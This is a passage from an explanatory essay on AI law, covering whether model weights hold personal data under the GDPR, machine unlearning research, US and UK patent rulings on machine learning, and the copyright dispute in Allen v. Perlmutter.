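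The Hamburg DPA's legal argument is better. Under the Court of Justice's case law, a person counts as identifiable only if the means of identifying them are lawful and don't take disproportionate time, cost and labour. The DPA pointed out that extraction takes expertise, that researchers need the original training data to confirm what they have extracted, and that bypassing a developer's safeguards may be a crime in Germany. It cited an attack whose 25 million queries cost only $200, but noted that this sum didn't include the researchers' skill and time or the work of checking the results against nine terabytes of text.

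A researcher measuring memorization needs to compare a model's output with its training data, but someone who asks a chatbot for a neighbour's phone number can check the answer by calling the number. *Language models with and without personal data*, by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, treats the prompt as the means of identification. On this view, whether a model contains personal data depends on how likely anyone is to enter that prompt in a given application.

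The Hamburg view also avoids a practical problem. If weights contain personal data, a small company that downloads a model may become responsible for information about strangers that it cannot find or list.

### The European Data Protection Board's test

National authorities coordinate through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). In September 2024 the Irish authority asked it whether a finished model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted that December, answered no, because personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights as mathematical objects and may be extractable. A model fine-tuned on recordings of one person to imitate that person's voice clearly contains personal data. Authorities have to examine other models individually.

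A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that somebody could extract the data of any person in the training set directly from the model, or obtain it through queries, on purpose or by accident. Authorities have to consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the technology available. A model that anyone can download therefore needs more testing than one that only employees can reach. An output filter can make users less likely to obtain data through queries, but it doesn't help against someone who has the weights.

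It is very hard to show that the likelihood is insignificant for everyone. Suppose a developer tests 10,000 people, chosen at random from 50 million in its training data, and extracts nothing about any of them. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000:

50,000,000 × 0.0003 = 15,000 people

The EDPB also says that a successful test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. A company's claim that its model is anonymous therefore depends heavily on its documentation of which sources it left out, which attacks it tried, and whether it used methods such as differential privacy, which limits how far any single record can affect the weights. If an authority can't confirm the claim from that documentation, it may find that the company has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

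| Question | Hamburg DPA | EDPB |
|---|---|---|
| Can a language model's weights contain personal data? | No | Yes, depending on the model |
| Does successful extraction show that they do? | Doubtful, since it takes great effort and may be illegal | Yes, if people are reasonably likely to use the method |
| What can an authority order a company to erase? | Inputs, outputs and training data | Also, in some cases, the model |
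| Does unlawful training affect later use? | No | It may, unless the model is anonymous |

If a company trains a model unlawfully, an authority can fine it or order it to erase part of the training set. If partial erasure isn't possible, the EDPB allows an order to erase the whole set, or the model itself, provided the order is proportionate. The EDPB also says authorities should consider gentler remedies, such as retraining. Companies that use somebody else's model should check how the developer made it, particularly if a court or authority has already found a violation.

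### Meta's users in Cologne

The best-known court case since the Opinion concerned training that had not yet begun. Meta had announced that from 27 May 2025 it would train its AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe. A consumer organisation, the Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen, asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to block the training, and the court refused on 23 May.

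After the summary examination usual in urgent proceedings, the judges accepted that Meta could rely on *legitimate interest*. This ground allows a company to process personal data without consent if it needs the data for a lawful purpose and people's own interests don't outweigh that purpose. The judges gave weight to the fact that the posts were already public, that Meta removed identifiers such as names and email addresses, and that users could object or make their posts private. They knew the data would include sensitive information about people who weren't users. The GDPR normally bans processing such information, but the court held that in this setting the ban takes effect only when the person concerned asks Meta to remove the item. The Hamburg authority had begun its own procedure against Meta and dropped it a few days after the ruling.

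The ruling relies on people being able to have their data removed, but it does not settle whether data can be removed from a trained model. Someone who objected before 27 May kept their posts out of the training. If someone objected in June, Meta could take their posts out of the data for its next model but could not remove them from weights it had already trained. The EDPB had anticipated this problem and suggested that developers wait a reasonable period between collecting data and using it, so that people have time to exercise their rights.

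In July 2025, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, published guidance asking developers to analyse whether their finished models are anonymous, test them with extraction attacks and document the result.

### The American orders to delete models

The United States has no general federal right to erasure. However, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and in several settlements it has required companies to destroy models as well as data.

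The FTC accused Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, of misleading users about face recognition and keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop face recognition technology, which it sold to businesses. In a 2021 settlement, it agreed to delete any models and algorithms it had developed, in whole or in part, with its users' photos. In 2022, WW (formerly Weight Watchers) agreed to similar terms and a $1.5 million penalty over Kurbo, a weight-management app that had collected children's data without their parents' permission. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which settled in December 2023, had used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and staff had confronted innocent customers after false matches. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for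 surveillance and had to delete the images and any models or algorithms derived from them.

These orders treat a model as a product made from its data, so a company that obtained the data wrongly shouldn't keep the model. Legal scholars call the remedy *algorithmic disgorgement*, after the rule that a wrongdoer gives up its profits. The underlying description of training is accurate in that every example affects the weights, but it ignores how much each one does. Everalbum also had to give up what its models had learned from the public datasets, and the FTC never had to show that anyone could extract a face.

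That makes the remedy easy to apply to a small, specialised model. For a general-purpose chatbot, "in whole or in part" would mean giving up the whole product over a tiny share of its data. The EDPB's insistence on proportionality is meant to prevent this. The wording could also cover later models, since a model that inherits weights, as Solar Open 2 did, is arguably developed in part with the data used to train its predecessor. No court had to decide these questions in the three cases, because the companies settled.

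### What engineers can do

Retraining without the data is the only method certain to work, but it is slow. Repeating even the early stages of Olmo 3's training would take longer than the month that the GDPR normally allows for one request, and a large developer would receive requests all the time. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a shortcut in 2021. The developer splits the data into, say, twenty parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers, so a request requires retraining only one of the twenty models. This weakens language models too much, because their ability comes largely from training one big model on everything. A developer can more realistically collect the requests and leave the data out of the next model, provided that it starts training that model from random numbers.

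*Machine unlearning* means adjusting a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain data. The simplest method runs a training step backwards. In the earlier example, training moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.48 and so raised the probability of "cat". To unlearn the sentence, the engineer adds the adjustment instead of subtracting it:

new weight = 0.48 + (0.0022 × 9) ≈ 0.50

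The probability of "cat" falls back to about 0.10. But the model uses the same weight for every other sentence about dogs and cats, and many later batches have adjusted it since, so reversing one step doesn't restore an earlier state. Engineers therefore usually train on two aims at once:

quantity to reduce = −(error on the texts to forget) + λ × (error on the texts to keep)

The number λ sets how strongly to protect the model's other abilities. The result approximates a retrained model, but nobody can say exactly how closely without retraining one.

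A developer can also filter the model's outputs. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-response whenever it was about to write certain names. One was that of Guido Scorza, a member of Italy's data protection authority, who had asked OpenAI to remove his data. Filtering is easy and works immediately, but it keeps the chatbot from discussing anyone else with the same name.

### Removing and suppressing

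*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) separates removing information from a model from suppressing it in the outputs, and argues that doing one doesn't accomplish the other. Suppose a developer deletes every page about Mia Müller from the training data and retrains the model. The weights now hold nothing from those pages, but the chatbot can still discuss her if a user pastes in an article, or guess her profession from what it has learned about other people. If the developer installs a filter instead, the chatbot stops discussing her but the weights don't change. A model is also distinct from its outputs and from the uses people make of them, so no change to the weights can guarantee what the chatbot will say or how people will use it.

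Approximate unlearning is supposed to remove information, but experiments suggest that it often only suppresses the information. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025). They applied several unlearning methods to language models that had been given extra training on news articles or the *Harry Potter* books. They then measured how much of the text the models still knew before and after rounding each weight to four bits, which people routinely do to run a model on a smaller computer. With the methods designed to protect a model's other abilities, the models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose, and 83% after rounding.

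This happens because these methods change each weight only slightly, to avoid damaging the model. Suppose the four-bit format allows only values a tenth apart, and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.48 to 0.46. Both numbers round to 0.5, so rounding erases the change.

Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger used a different test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They applied unlearning to a set of facts, then fine-tuned the model on some of them and tested it on the rest. None of the facts could be inferred from the others, so a right answer had to come from information still in the weights. For facts learned in pre-training, fine-tuning recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning.

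Whether suppression is good enough depends on the complaint. If a company's chatbot produces the Hamburg DPA's example output, "Mia Müller has lied", a filter may give Müller all she wants. A filter would do little for someone who is hiding from a violent ex-partner and whose address is in a downloadable model, since anyone can run the model without the filter.

Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) argue in *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* that a developer would remain liable even after perfect unlearning, because it broke the law when it copied the data, just as a thief who returns the goods has still stolen them. They assume, for the sake of argument, that the treated model gives every possible answer with exactly the same probability as a model retrained from scratch without the data. They write mainly about copyright and start from the premise that unlicensed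 training infringes, which Judges Alsup and Chhabria did not accept on the facts before them.

The point about past conduct is sound, and it also applies to privacy law, where an authority can fine a company for unlawful training whatever the company does afterwards. Utsunomiya and colleagues also hold that the weights remain an infringing copy after treatment. That is true of a model behind a filter and, given the experiments, plausible for a model after approximate unlearning. The EDPB is more permissive about later use, holding that if a developer trains a model unlawfully but then makes it truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running the model, and the earlier violation shouldn't affect its use.

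### The European proposals

The European Commission proposed changes to these rules in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One change would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information isn't personal for a company with no realistic means of identifying anyone from it. A company running a downloaded model could have used that definition to reach much the same result as the Hamburg thesis. Another change, a new Article 88c, would have confirmed that developers can rely on legitimate interest to train and operate AI.

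The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, rejected the new definition. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the EDPB and the EU's own data protection supervisor had also opposed it. The Council's April 2026 draft dropped the article on AI, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* treated the decision as final. But on 21 October the Council agreed a position that includes the article again, as Article 88 bis.

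noyb's *EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” of Europeans for AI companies* (2026), from the privacy group founded by Max Schrems, says that the article would make almost any processing lawful if it happens in the context of AI. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German summary, reads it more narrowly, because a company relying on legitimate interest must still weigh it against the interests of the people concerned. The Council's draft from February supports the narrower reading, since its introductory recitals preserve all the other conditions for legitimate interest. Developers already relied on this ground, as Meta did in Cologne, so the article would mostly give them certainty.

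The rule on sensitive data, such as health information, matters more for erasure. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) states in its recitals that such data may be "memorised" in a model, which contradicts the Hamburg thesis. A company that finds any must remove it. If removal would take disproportionate effort, notably because it would mean re-engineering the model, the company must instead keep the data out of outputs and away from third parties. According to KIberblick, the October position keeps that structure. Suppressing the data would thus become a lawful substitute for removing it, at least when the developer never meant to collect it. A company that publishes its model's weights might not be able to rely on suppression, because anyone who downloads the weights also receives any data they contain.

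None of this is law yet, although the package's changes to the AI Act are already in force. Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, but noyb counts Germany among the position's supporters. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. It can negotiate a final text with the Council only after that.

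## Training as routine computing: Recentive v. Fox and Ex parte Desjardins

Training a model on something new can damage its other abilities, as unlearning can. Whether a company can patent a solution to that problem depends on how much of training counts as ordinary computing. A US appeals court and the US Patent Office issued their main decisions on that question five months apart in 2025.

### Why patent law asks about abstract ideas

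A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to an invention for a limited time, and in return the inventor must publish how it works. The numbered *claims* at the end of the patent define what the right covers. Section 101 of the US Patent Act allows patents on any new and useful process or machine, but the Supreme Court has excluded laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas, including mathematical formulas. The Court reasoned that these are the basic tools of science and that a monopoly on one would slow everyone else's research.

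An applicant could easily get around the bar on patenting abstract ideas if describing a formula and adding "on a computer" were enough. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Supreme Court therefore told judges to ask first whether a claim is directed to an abstract idea and, if so, whether it adds an inventive concept beyond an instruction to apply the idea. For software, the Federal Circuit, which hears nearly all US patent appeals, asks at the first step whether the inventor improved what computers can do or only used a computer as a tool. This test is hard to apply to machine learning because training consists entirely of arithmetic and developers run it on computers that anyone can buy.

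### Scheduling with any suitable technique

Recentive Analytics sells scheduling software to broadcasters and sports leagues. Part of its business is the *network map*, which specifies the game each local television station shows at each time. The NFL played 272 games in its 2022 season for about 200 regional markets, so a single week allowed over a million possible maps. Recentive sued Fox for infringing four patents, two on network maps and two on scheduling live events such as concert tours. A trial judge in Delaware dismissed the suit before hearing evidence, and the Federal Circuit upheld the dismissal in April 2025. Recentive Analytics' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025), which asks the Supreme Court to hear the case, reprints Judge Timothy Dyk's opinion for the Federal Circuit.

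The main claim on event scheduling covers a method in which a computer takes in facts about past events, such as venues and ticket prices, and a target such as attendance or profit. It "iteratively" trains a neural network or a support vector machine (an older kind of model) to find how the facts relate to the target. A user then enters the details of a planned tour and says which targets matter most, and the model produces a schedule. If something changes, such as a venue dropping out, the computer gives the change to the model and gets a new schedule. Elsewhere in the patent, Recentive wrote that "any suitable machine learning technique" would do.

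Recentive argued that repeated training and updating made its invention more than generic machine learning. Dyk replied that both are "incident to the very nature of machine learning". He relied on statements by Recentive's own lawyers, who had written that using machine learning necessarily includes iterative training, and had told the trial judge that the algorithm is updated and improved over time based on the input. They had also said that Recentive was not claiming the machine learning technique itself. The court held that a patent is ineligible if it only applies generic machine learning to a new kind of data, without disclosing an improvement to the model.

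Recentive made that last concession on purpose. According to Patently-O's *"Do it on AI" claims are Abstract Ideas* (2025), its lawyer told the appeal judges that a claim to a better algorithm would have been barred as mathematics. Applicants may therefore be told that the technique is generic if they claim an application of machine learning, or that it is a formula if they claim a better technique.

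### How ordinary is retraining?

Dyk was right about repeated training, because every training run repeats the step from the dog-and-cat example many times. The word "iteratively" therefore adds nothing to a claim about training an unspecified model.

The statement about updating is false of most models, which keep the same weights until their developer releases a new version. The court took it from Recentive, whose claim conflates producing a new schedule with improving the model. When a venue drops out, a fixed model can take that news as input and produce a new schedule without any training. To make the model more accurate, as the claim says, the computer would also need an outcome to train on, such as how many tickets the rescheduled concert sold, and nobody has that number at that point. The mistake probably made no difference, because running a fixed model on a new input is even more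 ordinary than retraining it. Dyk's second reason, that Recentive had never explained how it achieved any improvement, doesn't depend on the mistake.

In its petition, Recentive argued that the Federal Circuit had misunderstood machine learning. It said, with some justification, that much of the skill lies in adapting known techniques to a new problem by choosing the data, the inputs and the constraints. The K2 Team's search for the right mixture of training data is an example. But Recentive included few such choices in its claim, which lists venues, prices and fees as alternatives and requires only one of them. Recentive also objected that the court wanted a step-by-step account of an improvement that emerges from training. Nobody can explain why each weight ends up with its value, but a developer can describe the data, the objective and the order of the stages, as the K2 Team did.

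Recentive's stronger objection was that unoriginal uses of machine learning should be dealt with by the rules that an invention must be new and not obvious, which judges apply by comparing it with earlier technology. It warned that under the Federal Circuit's rule a seizure detector for a smart watch would be ineligible, however original, unless its inventor had also improved the underlying model. Dyk's ruling leaves some room for such inventions, since it covers only patents that "do no more" than apply generic techniques. On 8 December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to hear the case, according to its docket for *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp* (2025).

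### Catastrophic forgetting and DeepMind's remedy

Retraining a model is easy, but preserving its earlier abilities is a research problem. A network trained on task A and then on task B may abruptly lose its ability to do task A. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described this problem, known as *catastrophic forgetting*, in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). Training on B changes weights that A depends on, and the error for B doesn't measure how well the network still does A.

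Take a model with two weights, both at 0.50 after training on task A. The first matters a great deal to A and the second hardly at all:

error on A = 10 × (first weight − 0.50)² + 0.1 × (second weight − 0.50)²

Task B only needs the two weights to add up to 1.40:

error on B = (first weight + second weight − 1.40)²

Ordinary training on B raises both weights equally, to 0.70. That solves B but ruins A, although changing only the second weight could also have solved B.

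DeepMind's remedy, *elastic weight consolidation*, steers training towards that kind of solution. Guillaume Desjardins and five colleagues applied to patent it. Patent Trial and Appeal Board's *Ex parte Desjardins* (2025) sets out the claimed method, which amounts to this:

1. Start with a model trained on a first task and keep a record of its weights.
2. Score how important each weight is to that task, by estimating how probable its present value is, given the first task's data, compared with other values. If only a narrow range of values would work, the weight is important.
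3. Train the model on the second task, but add a penalty for moving important weights.

With the usual form of penalty, training reduces this quantity:

error on B + λ × the sum, over all weights, of importance × (new value − old value)²

As in the unlearning formula, λ sets how strongly to protect the old abilities. *EWGN* (2025), a paper on a related method, compares the penalty to a spring that holds each weight near its old value and is stiffer for the weights that matter most. With importance scores of 10 and 0.1 and λ at 1, the example comes out as follows:

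| | First weight | Second weight | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.16 |
| After ordinary training on B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.404 | 0 |
| After training on B with the penalty | 0.504 | 0.860 | 0.013 | 0.001 |

The penalty works so well here because it exactly matches the error on A. In a real network, the scores are estimates and ignore many interactions between weights. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the research on altered images of handwritten digits and found that the method greatly reduced forgetting but made learning the new task slightly less efficient.

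### Desjardins at the Patent Office

An examiner rejected DeepMind's patent claims as obvious. In March 2025 the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, the Patent Office's internal tribunal, agreed and added its own objection that the method was an abstract idea. On 26 September a review panel that included John Squires, the Office's new director, threw out the added objection, as USPTO's *Appeals Review Panel vacates PTAB new ground of rejection* announced. Recentive's petition quoted the panel's criticism that the Board had "essentially equated any machine learning with an unpatentable 'algorithm'" without adequate explanation.

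The panel accepted that the claims contain mathematics but found them eligible because they improve "how the machine learning model itself operates" (Kim, 2025, *Advance notice of change to the MPEP*). It credited the method with protecting what the model learned on earlier tasks, using less storage and making the system simpler. The storage saving is plausible, because the obvious alternatives are to keep a separate model for every task or to keep all the old data and retrain on it. Kim, whose memo added the ruling to the examiners' manual, told examiners that an applicant's bare assertion of an improvement isn't enough. The application has to describe the improvement in enough detail for a specialist to recognise it, and the claim has to include the steps that produce it.

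*Desjardins* appears consistent with *Recentive*, since Dyk asked for a disclosed improvement to the model and DeepMind had one. But every step DeepMind added is a calculation, and the steps improve another calculation. The panel treated the model as technology and relied on *Enfish*, a 2016 Federal Circuit ruling that allowed a patent on an improved database table. A judge who sees the model as a formula might find only better mathematics, as Recentive's lawyer feared. *Recentive* left the question open, and the panel's ruling binds the Board but not the Federal Circuit.

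The panel left in place the Board's finding that the method was obvious, although that finding relied on a doubtful description of training. One of the five earlier documents the examiner had combined, by Mehanna, scored the importance of a model's *inputs*, such as a user's demographic details. DeepMind objected that these are not the model's parameters, meaning its weights. The Board held that "parameters" could reasonably include inputs. Under the claim, however, training determines the parameters' values, and training does not determine a user's age. The Board offered an alternative reading based on another document, so this mistake may not have decided the matter. It also accepted the examiner's reason for combining the documents, which was to reduce a model's error. All training has that aim, so the same reason would justify combining almost any two papers in the field. The European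 Patent Office's *Training Machine Learning Models on Multiple Machine Learning Tasks* (2023) records that DeepMind obtained a European patent from the same application family in May 2023.

The Board has since used *Desjardins* to approve other claims. Fish & Richardson, the law firm that handled DeepMind's application, reports one decision on an AI-based business method in *PTAB reverses 101 rejection under Desjardins framework*. JD Supra's *The recent expansion of patent eligibility for AI inventions before the USPTO* reports that in *Ex parte Brush* the Board credited a system with easing bottlenecks between data storage and analysis. This test is looser than the one in *Desjardins*, because faster data handling doesn't obviously change how a model operates.

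The Federal Circuit has been less receptive to software patents in general. In September 2026 it reversed a ruling that claims for calculating profitability were eligible (Esfandiari 2026, *CAFC Finds Profitability-Calculation Patent Claims Ineligible*). The Supreme Court denied two more petitions about computer-related inventions on 16 November (Brachmann 2026, *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit's Section 101 Analysis*). An applicant may therefore win a patent on a training method from the Office and lose it when a competitor challenges it in court. In July 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee took up the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act, a bill to rewrite the eligibility rules.

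### Is a neural network a computer program?

British law instead bars patents on "programs for computers" as such, following the European Patent Convention. Emotional Perception AI applied to patent a system that recommends music and other media files by their emotional effect. Faegre Drinker's *UK Supreme Court Sets New Standard for AI Patentability* (2026) explains that the company trains a neural network to align a file's measurable properties, such as tempo and tone, with the feelings people associate with the file.

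The UK's patent office refused Emotional Perception AI's application, the High Court sided with the company, and the Court of Appeal restored the refusal in 2024. On 11 February 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the company's appeal, though it rejected its main argument about neural networks. *Press Summary of Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (UK Supreme Court, 2026) gives the reasons.

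Engineers can run a neural network as software on a laptop or build it as a circuit in which physical components such as resistors act as the weights. The company argued that "computer" meant a conventional digital computer. The judges disagreed because this would tie the law to one technology and leave out analogue and quantum machines. They defined a program as a set of instructions that a computer of any kind can follow to manipulate data in a desired way. They reasoned that the network is not itself hardware, since it can run on many kinds of hardware. A circuit built as a neural network is therefore a machine that runs a program, even if nobody ever loads a file onto it.

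This definition doesn't depend on who wrote the instructions, so it doesn't matter that the weights are set by training and not by a programmer. The Court of Appeal had identified the weights as the program, which is only partly accurate because a file of weights does nothing until other code specifies how to combine the numbers. The Supreme Court's account describes the technology better because it covers the weights together with the operations that use them. The definition may be too broad, though, because an analogue filter in a radio also manipulates a signal in a desired way, and few engineers would call it a program.

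None of this decided the appeal. The Supreme Court dropped a test that British courts had used since 2006 and adopted the European Patent Office's approach, under which a claim escapes the exclusion if it involves any physical hardware, however ordinary. The company's network has to run on hardware, so its claims passed, and the type of hardware made no difference. The judges called this a "very low hurdle". The Supreme Court then sent the application back to the patent office for a harder test, in which an examiner disregards any features that don't contribute to the invention's technical character and decides whether the rest is new and inventive. Recentive's claims would probably pass the hardware test in Britain too, and their originality would be examined at the later stage, which is when Recentive wanted American judges to consider it.

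### Routine computing and reading

Patent judges can treat training as routine computing while Judge Alsup likens it to reading, because patent judges look for what the inventor added to existing technology, while the first fair use factor concerns the purpose of the copying. People can use a routine technology, such as a photocopier, for a new purpose, so a court could consistently hold that Anthropic's training methods were ordinary and that its use of books was transformative.

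The judges' different treatment of speed also makes sense. Dyk held that doing a human task faster doesn't make a method eligible for a patent, since the speed comes from the computer, which the applicant didn't invent. Chhabria counted speed against AI companies under the fourth fair use factor, which concerns market harm. An author who loses sales is harmed whether or not the defendant invented the computer.

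Comparing training to human reading would not help a patent applicant. American patent law also treats steps that a person could perform mentally as abstract, so a company that persuades a copyright judge that its model learns as readers do gives patent examiners a reason to reject its applications.

Courts deciding different legal questions should still work from the same facts about machine learning. Recentive's lawyers told a court that machine learning algorithms are updated over time based on the input, and Judge Dyk quoted them in a published opinion. The statement did little harm in that case, but it would mislead a judge who relied on it to decide whether a product had changed after its sale.

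## Does a prompt control the output? Allen v. Perlmutter and the US Copyright Office

The disputes discussed so far concern how companies build models, but users also want to know whether they own the pictures and texts the models produce. In the United States, ownership depends on how much of the result a person controlled, so officials have had to work out how much control a *prompt*, the typed request, gives the user over a picture.

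### A photograph of Oscar Wilde

American copyright law protects only what a human has authored. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, challenged that rule by naming his software as the author of a picture. A federal appeals court ruled against him in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, as Mills (2026) reports in *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*. Thaler had said he played no part in making the picture, so the ruling doesn't settle whether users who do play a part, as most do, are authors.

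Both sides of that argument rely on *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony*, an 1884 case about a photograph of Oscar Wilde. A printing company that had copied the picture argued that it had no author because a machine had made it. The Supreme Court defined an author as "he to whom anything owes its origin" and ruled for the photographer, Napoleon Sarony, who had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, arranged the light and drawn out the expression. A person can therefore use a machine and still be the author. But the Court relied on choices visible in the picture, and it did not decide whether a purely mechanical photograph would qualify for copyright.

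Later cases about commissioned work drew finer distinctions. Someone who tells programmers what a program should do is not its author, and neither is a builder who gives an architect a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan. But a man who told a printer in detail how to combine a set of maps was the author of the result, because the printer only carried out his instructions mechanically. Lawyers disagree about which of these people someone who writes prompts resembles.

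### The Copyright Office's report

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone don't give users enough control to be authors of the output. In the Office's view, a prompt conveys ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, and the system turns them into a particular picture.

To illustrate the limits of a prompt's control, Copyright Office staff asked Google's Gemini for a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, with some twenty further terms about fog, lighting and focus. The image included the cat and the pipe but not the "highly detailed wood" in the prompt. The prompt didn't specify the cat's breed, colouring or pose, so Gemini supplied them. It also added an unrequested human hand holding the newspaper. When staff entered the same prompt again,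 they got a very different cat.

The Office treated this variation as further evidence that users lack control. It also concluded that revising a prompt many times doesn't help, because copyright doesn't reward effort and each new attempt leaves the result to chance again. Some systems rewrite the user's prompt before using it, which the Office thought weakens the user's claim further.

Several commenters argued to the Office that a user becomes the author by choosing the best result. One compared this to a painter who keeps dabbing until the canvas looks right. Daniel Gervais, a law professor, answered that someone who goes into a gallery looking for a painting of an elephant at sunset and finds one hasn't painted it. The Office agreed with him. Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag, however, thought a prompt could be detailed enough that the output reflects the user's own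 conception, and that the user should then count as an author.

### Jason Allen's 624 prompts

Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. That September he applied to register the picture without mentioning AI. An examiner learned from the press that he had used it and asked for his prompts. He refused, comparing disclosure to explaining a magic trick, and described the prompts only in general terms, such as subject, tone, colours and period style.

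The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts how Allen said he made the image. He entered prompts at least 624 times and got four images each time. He chose one, had Midjourney produce variations of it, and picked a favourite. He then retouched that image in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software. The examiner offered to register Allen's own additions if he disclaimed the part that Midjourney had generated. Allen declined, and the Office refused registration, then rejected both of his requests for reconsideration.

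Allen sued in September 2024. According to Law360's running list of coverage, *Allen v. Perlmutter*, he later hired Thaler's lawyer, and in August 2025 he compared his use of AI to the use of a camera. The latest entry, from January 2026, covers the Office's reply, and the list includes no ruling.

Even a ruling for Allen might be narrow. The judge reviews only the record the Office had, which concerns Midjourney as it worked in 2022. If the judge finds the refusal unlawful, the usual remedy is to send the application back to the Office to reconsider. The Office could also win without a broad ruling on prompts, if the judge finds that Midjourney generated more than a trivial part of the picture and that Allen should have disclaimed that part.

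### Where the randomness comes from

Stable Diffusion and many similar image generators start from a grid of random numbers, which looks like television static, and remove the static in a few dozen steps. At each step, the model estimates how much of each number is noise, once with the prompt and once without it. The system then exaggerates the difference:

estimate used = estimate without prompt + g × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

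Suppose the estimates for one number in the grid are 0.30 without the prompt and 0.34 with it. If g is 7, the system uses 0.30 + 7 × 0.04 = 0.58. Many programs let users change g, which sets how strongly the prompt affects the picture. But the picture also depends on the static the system started with, so the same prompt can produce many different pictures.

A formula produces the static from a starting number called the *seed*, so the static isn't truly random. The system normally picks a new seed for each request, but a Midjourney user who sets the seed to 123 and repeats the prompt with the same settings gets a nearly identical image. The U.S. Copyright Office explained seeds in its report. When it later argued from varying outputs, it mentioned them only in a footnote, where it said that even a fixed seed doesn't always guarantee perfect consistency. But getting a nearly identical image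 is far from getting a very different cat, so "the same prompt gives different pictures" is true mainly when the user doesn't set the seed.

### Repeating, predicting and determining

Correcting that description doesn't help Allen much. One exhibit in his case shows twelve Midjourney images for the prompt "celadon owl pitcher", all green ceramic owls with different shapes, shades and eyes. Since the prompt was the same each time, the differences can't have come from it. A user could get the same owl every time by fixing the seed, but she would have chosen the seed without knowing which owl it would produce. If a company removed the randomness, each prompt would always give the same picture, and the Office would lose its argument from variation even though users would be choosing no more than before.

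The debate tends to merge the ability to repeat an output, the ability to predict it, and the power to determine its expression. These can come apart:

| | Can the person repeat it? | Can the person predict it? | Who determines the expression? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson Pollock splattering paint | No | Roughly | Pollock |
| A customer ordering a print from a catalogue | Yes | Yes | The artist who made it |
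| A short prompt with a random seed | No | Subject and style | Mostly the system |
| The same prompt with a fixed seed | Yes | In detail only after one run | Mostly the system |
| The user's own drawing, given to the system with a prompt | Yes, with a fixed seed | The layout too | The user, for whatever survives from the drawing |

Copyright depends on the last column. The Office accepted this when it distinguished Pollock, who chose his colours and layers and made each movement himself. It wrote that the issue is the degree of control "rather than the predictability of the outcome", and the government's lawyers say in Allen's case that randomness is no bar in itself. (Predictability matters more when somebody has to answer for an output nobody foresaw.)

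Engineers could measure how far Allen's prompt controlled the image better than either side has. They could run his final prompt with a hundred different seeds and note which features appear every time. Some features recur only because of the model's defaults, so the engineers would also have to vary the prompt. Features that appeared or disappeared with Allen's words would be his contribution. A judge would still have to decide whether "an opera in space" is an idea and whether the placement of each figure is expression, but would know which features depended on the words. Nobody can run this test while Allen keeps his prompts secret, which hurts his case more than the Office's.

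The dice comparison fits someone who keeps resubmitting one prompt better than someone who changes the wording after studying each result, because new words change the odds. The Office points out that nothing suggests Allen's first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney processed the 624th. That is probably right about the software, but Allen could learn from each result which words worked. Choosing among the results adds only about as much information as answering eleven yes-or-no questions, since 624 prompts at four images each give 2,496 images.

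### Cameras and commissions

Allen's best argument is that photographers don't determine everything in their pictures either. The light, the street and the passers-by supply most of the detail, yet a lucky snapshot can have copyright. He also cites a 1951 ruling on engravings, in which an appeals court remarked that an artist whose hand slips at a clap of thunder may adopt the accident as his own. The Office answers that the slip still comes from the artist's hand, whereas Midjourney's expression comes from random noise and a trained model. It adds that a photographer's copyright doesn't cover everything in the frame, citing a case in which the court excluded a father's and daughter's pose and clothing and the church behind them.

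That answer has a weakness, since photographers don't normally have to disclaim the church and the sky when they register a picture. The Office could reply that everyone knows a photographer didn't make the sky, but nobody can tell from Allen's picture which parts he made.

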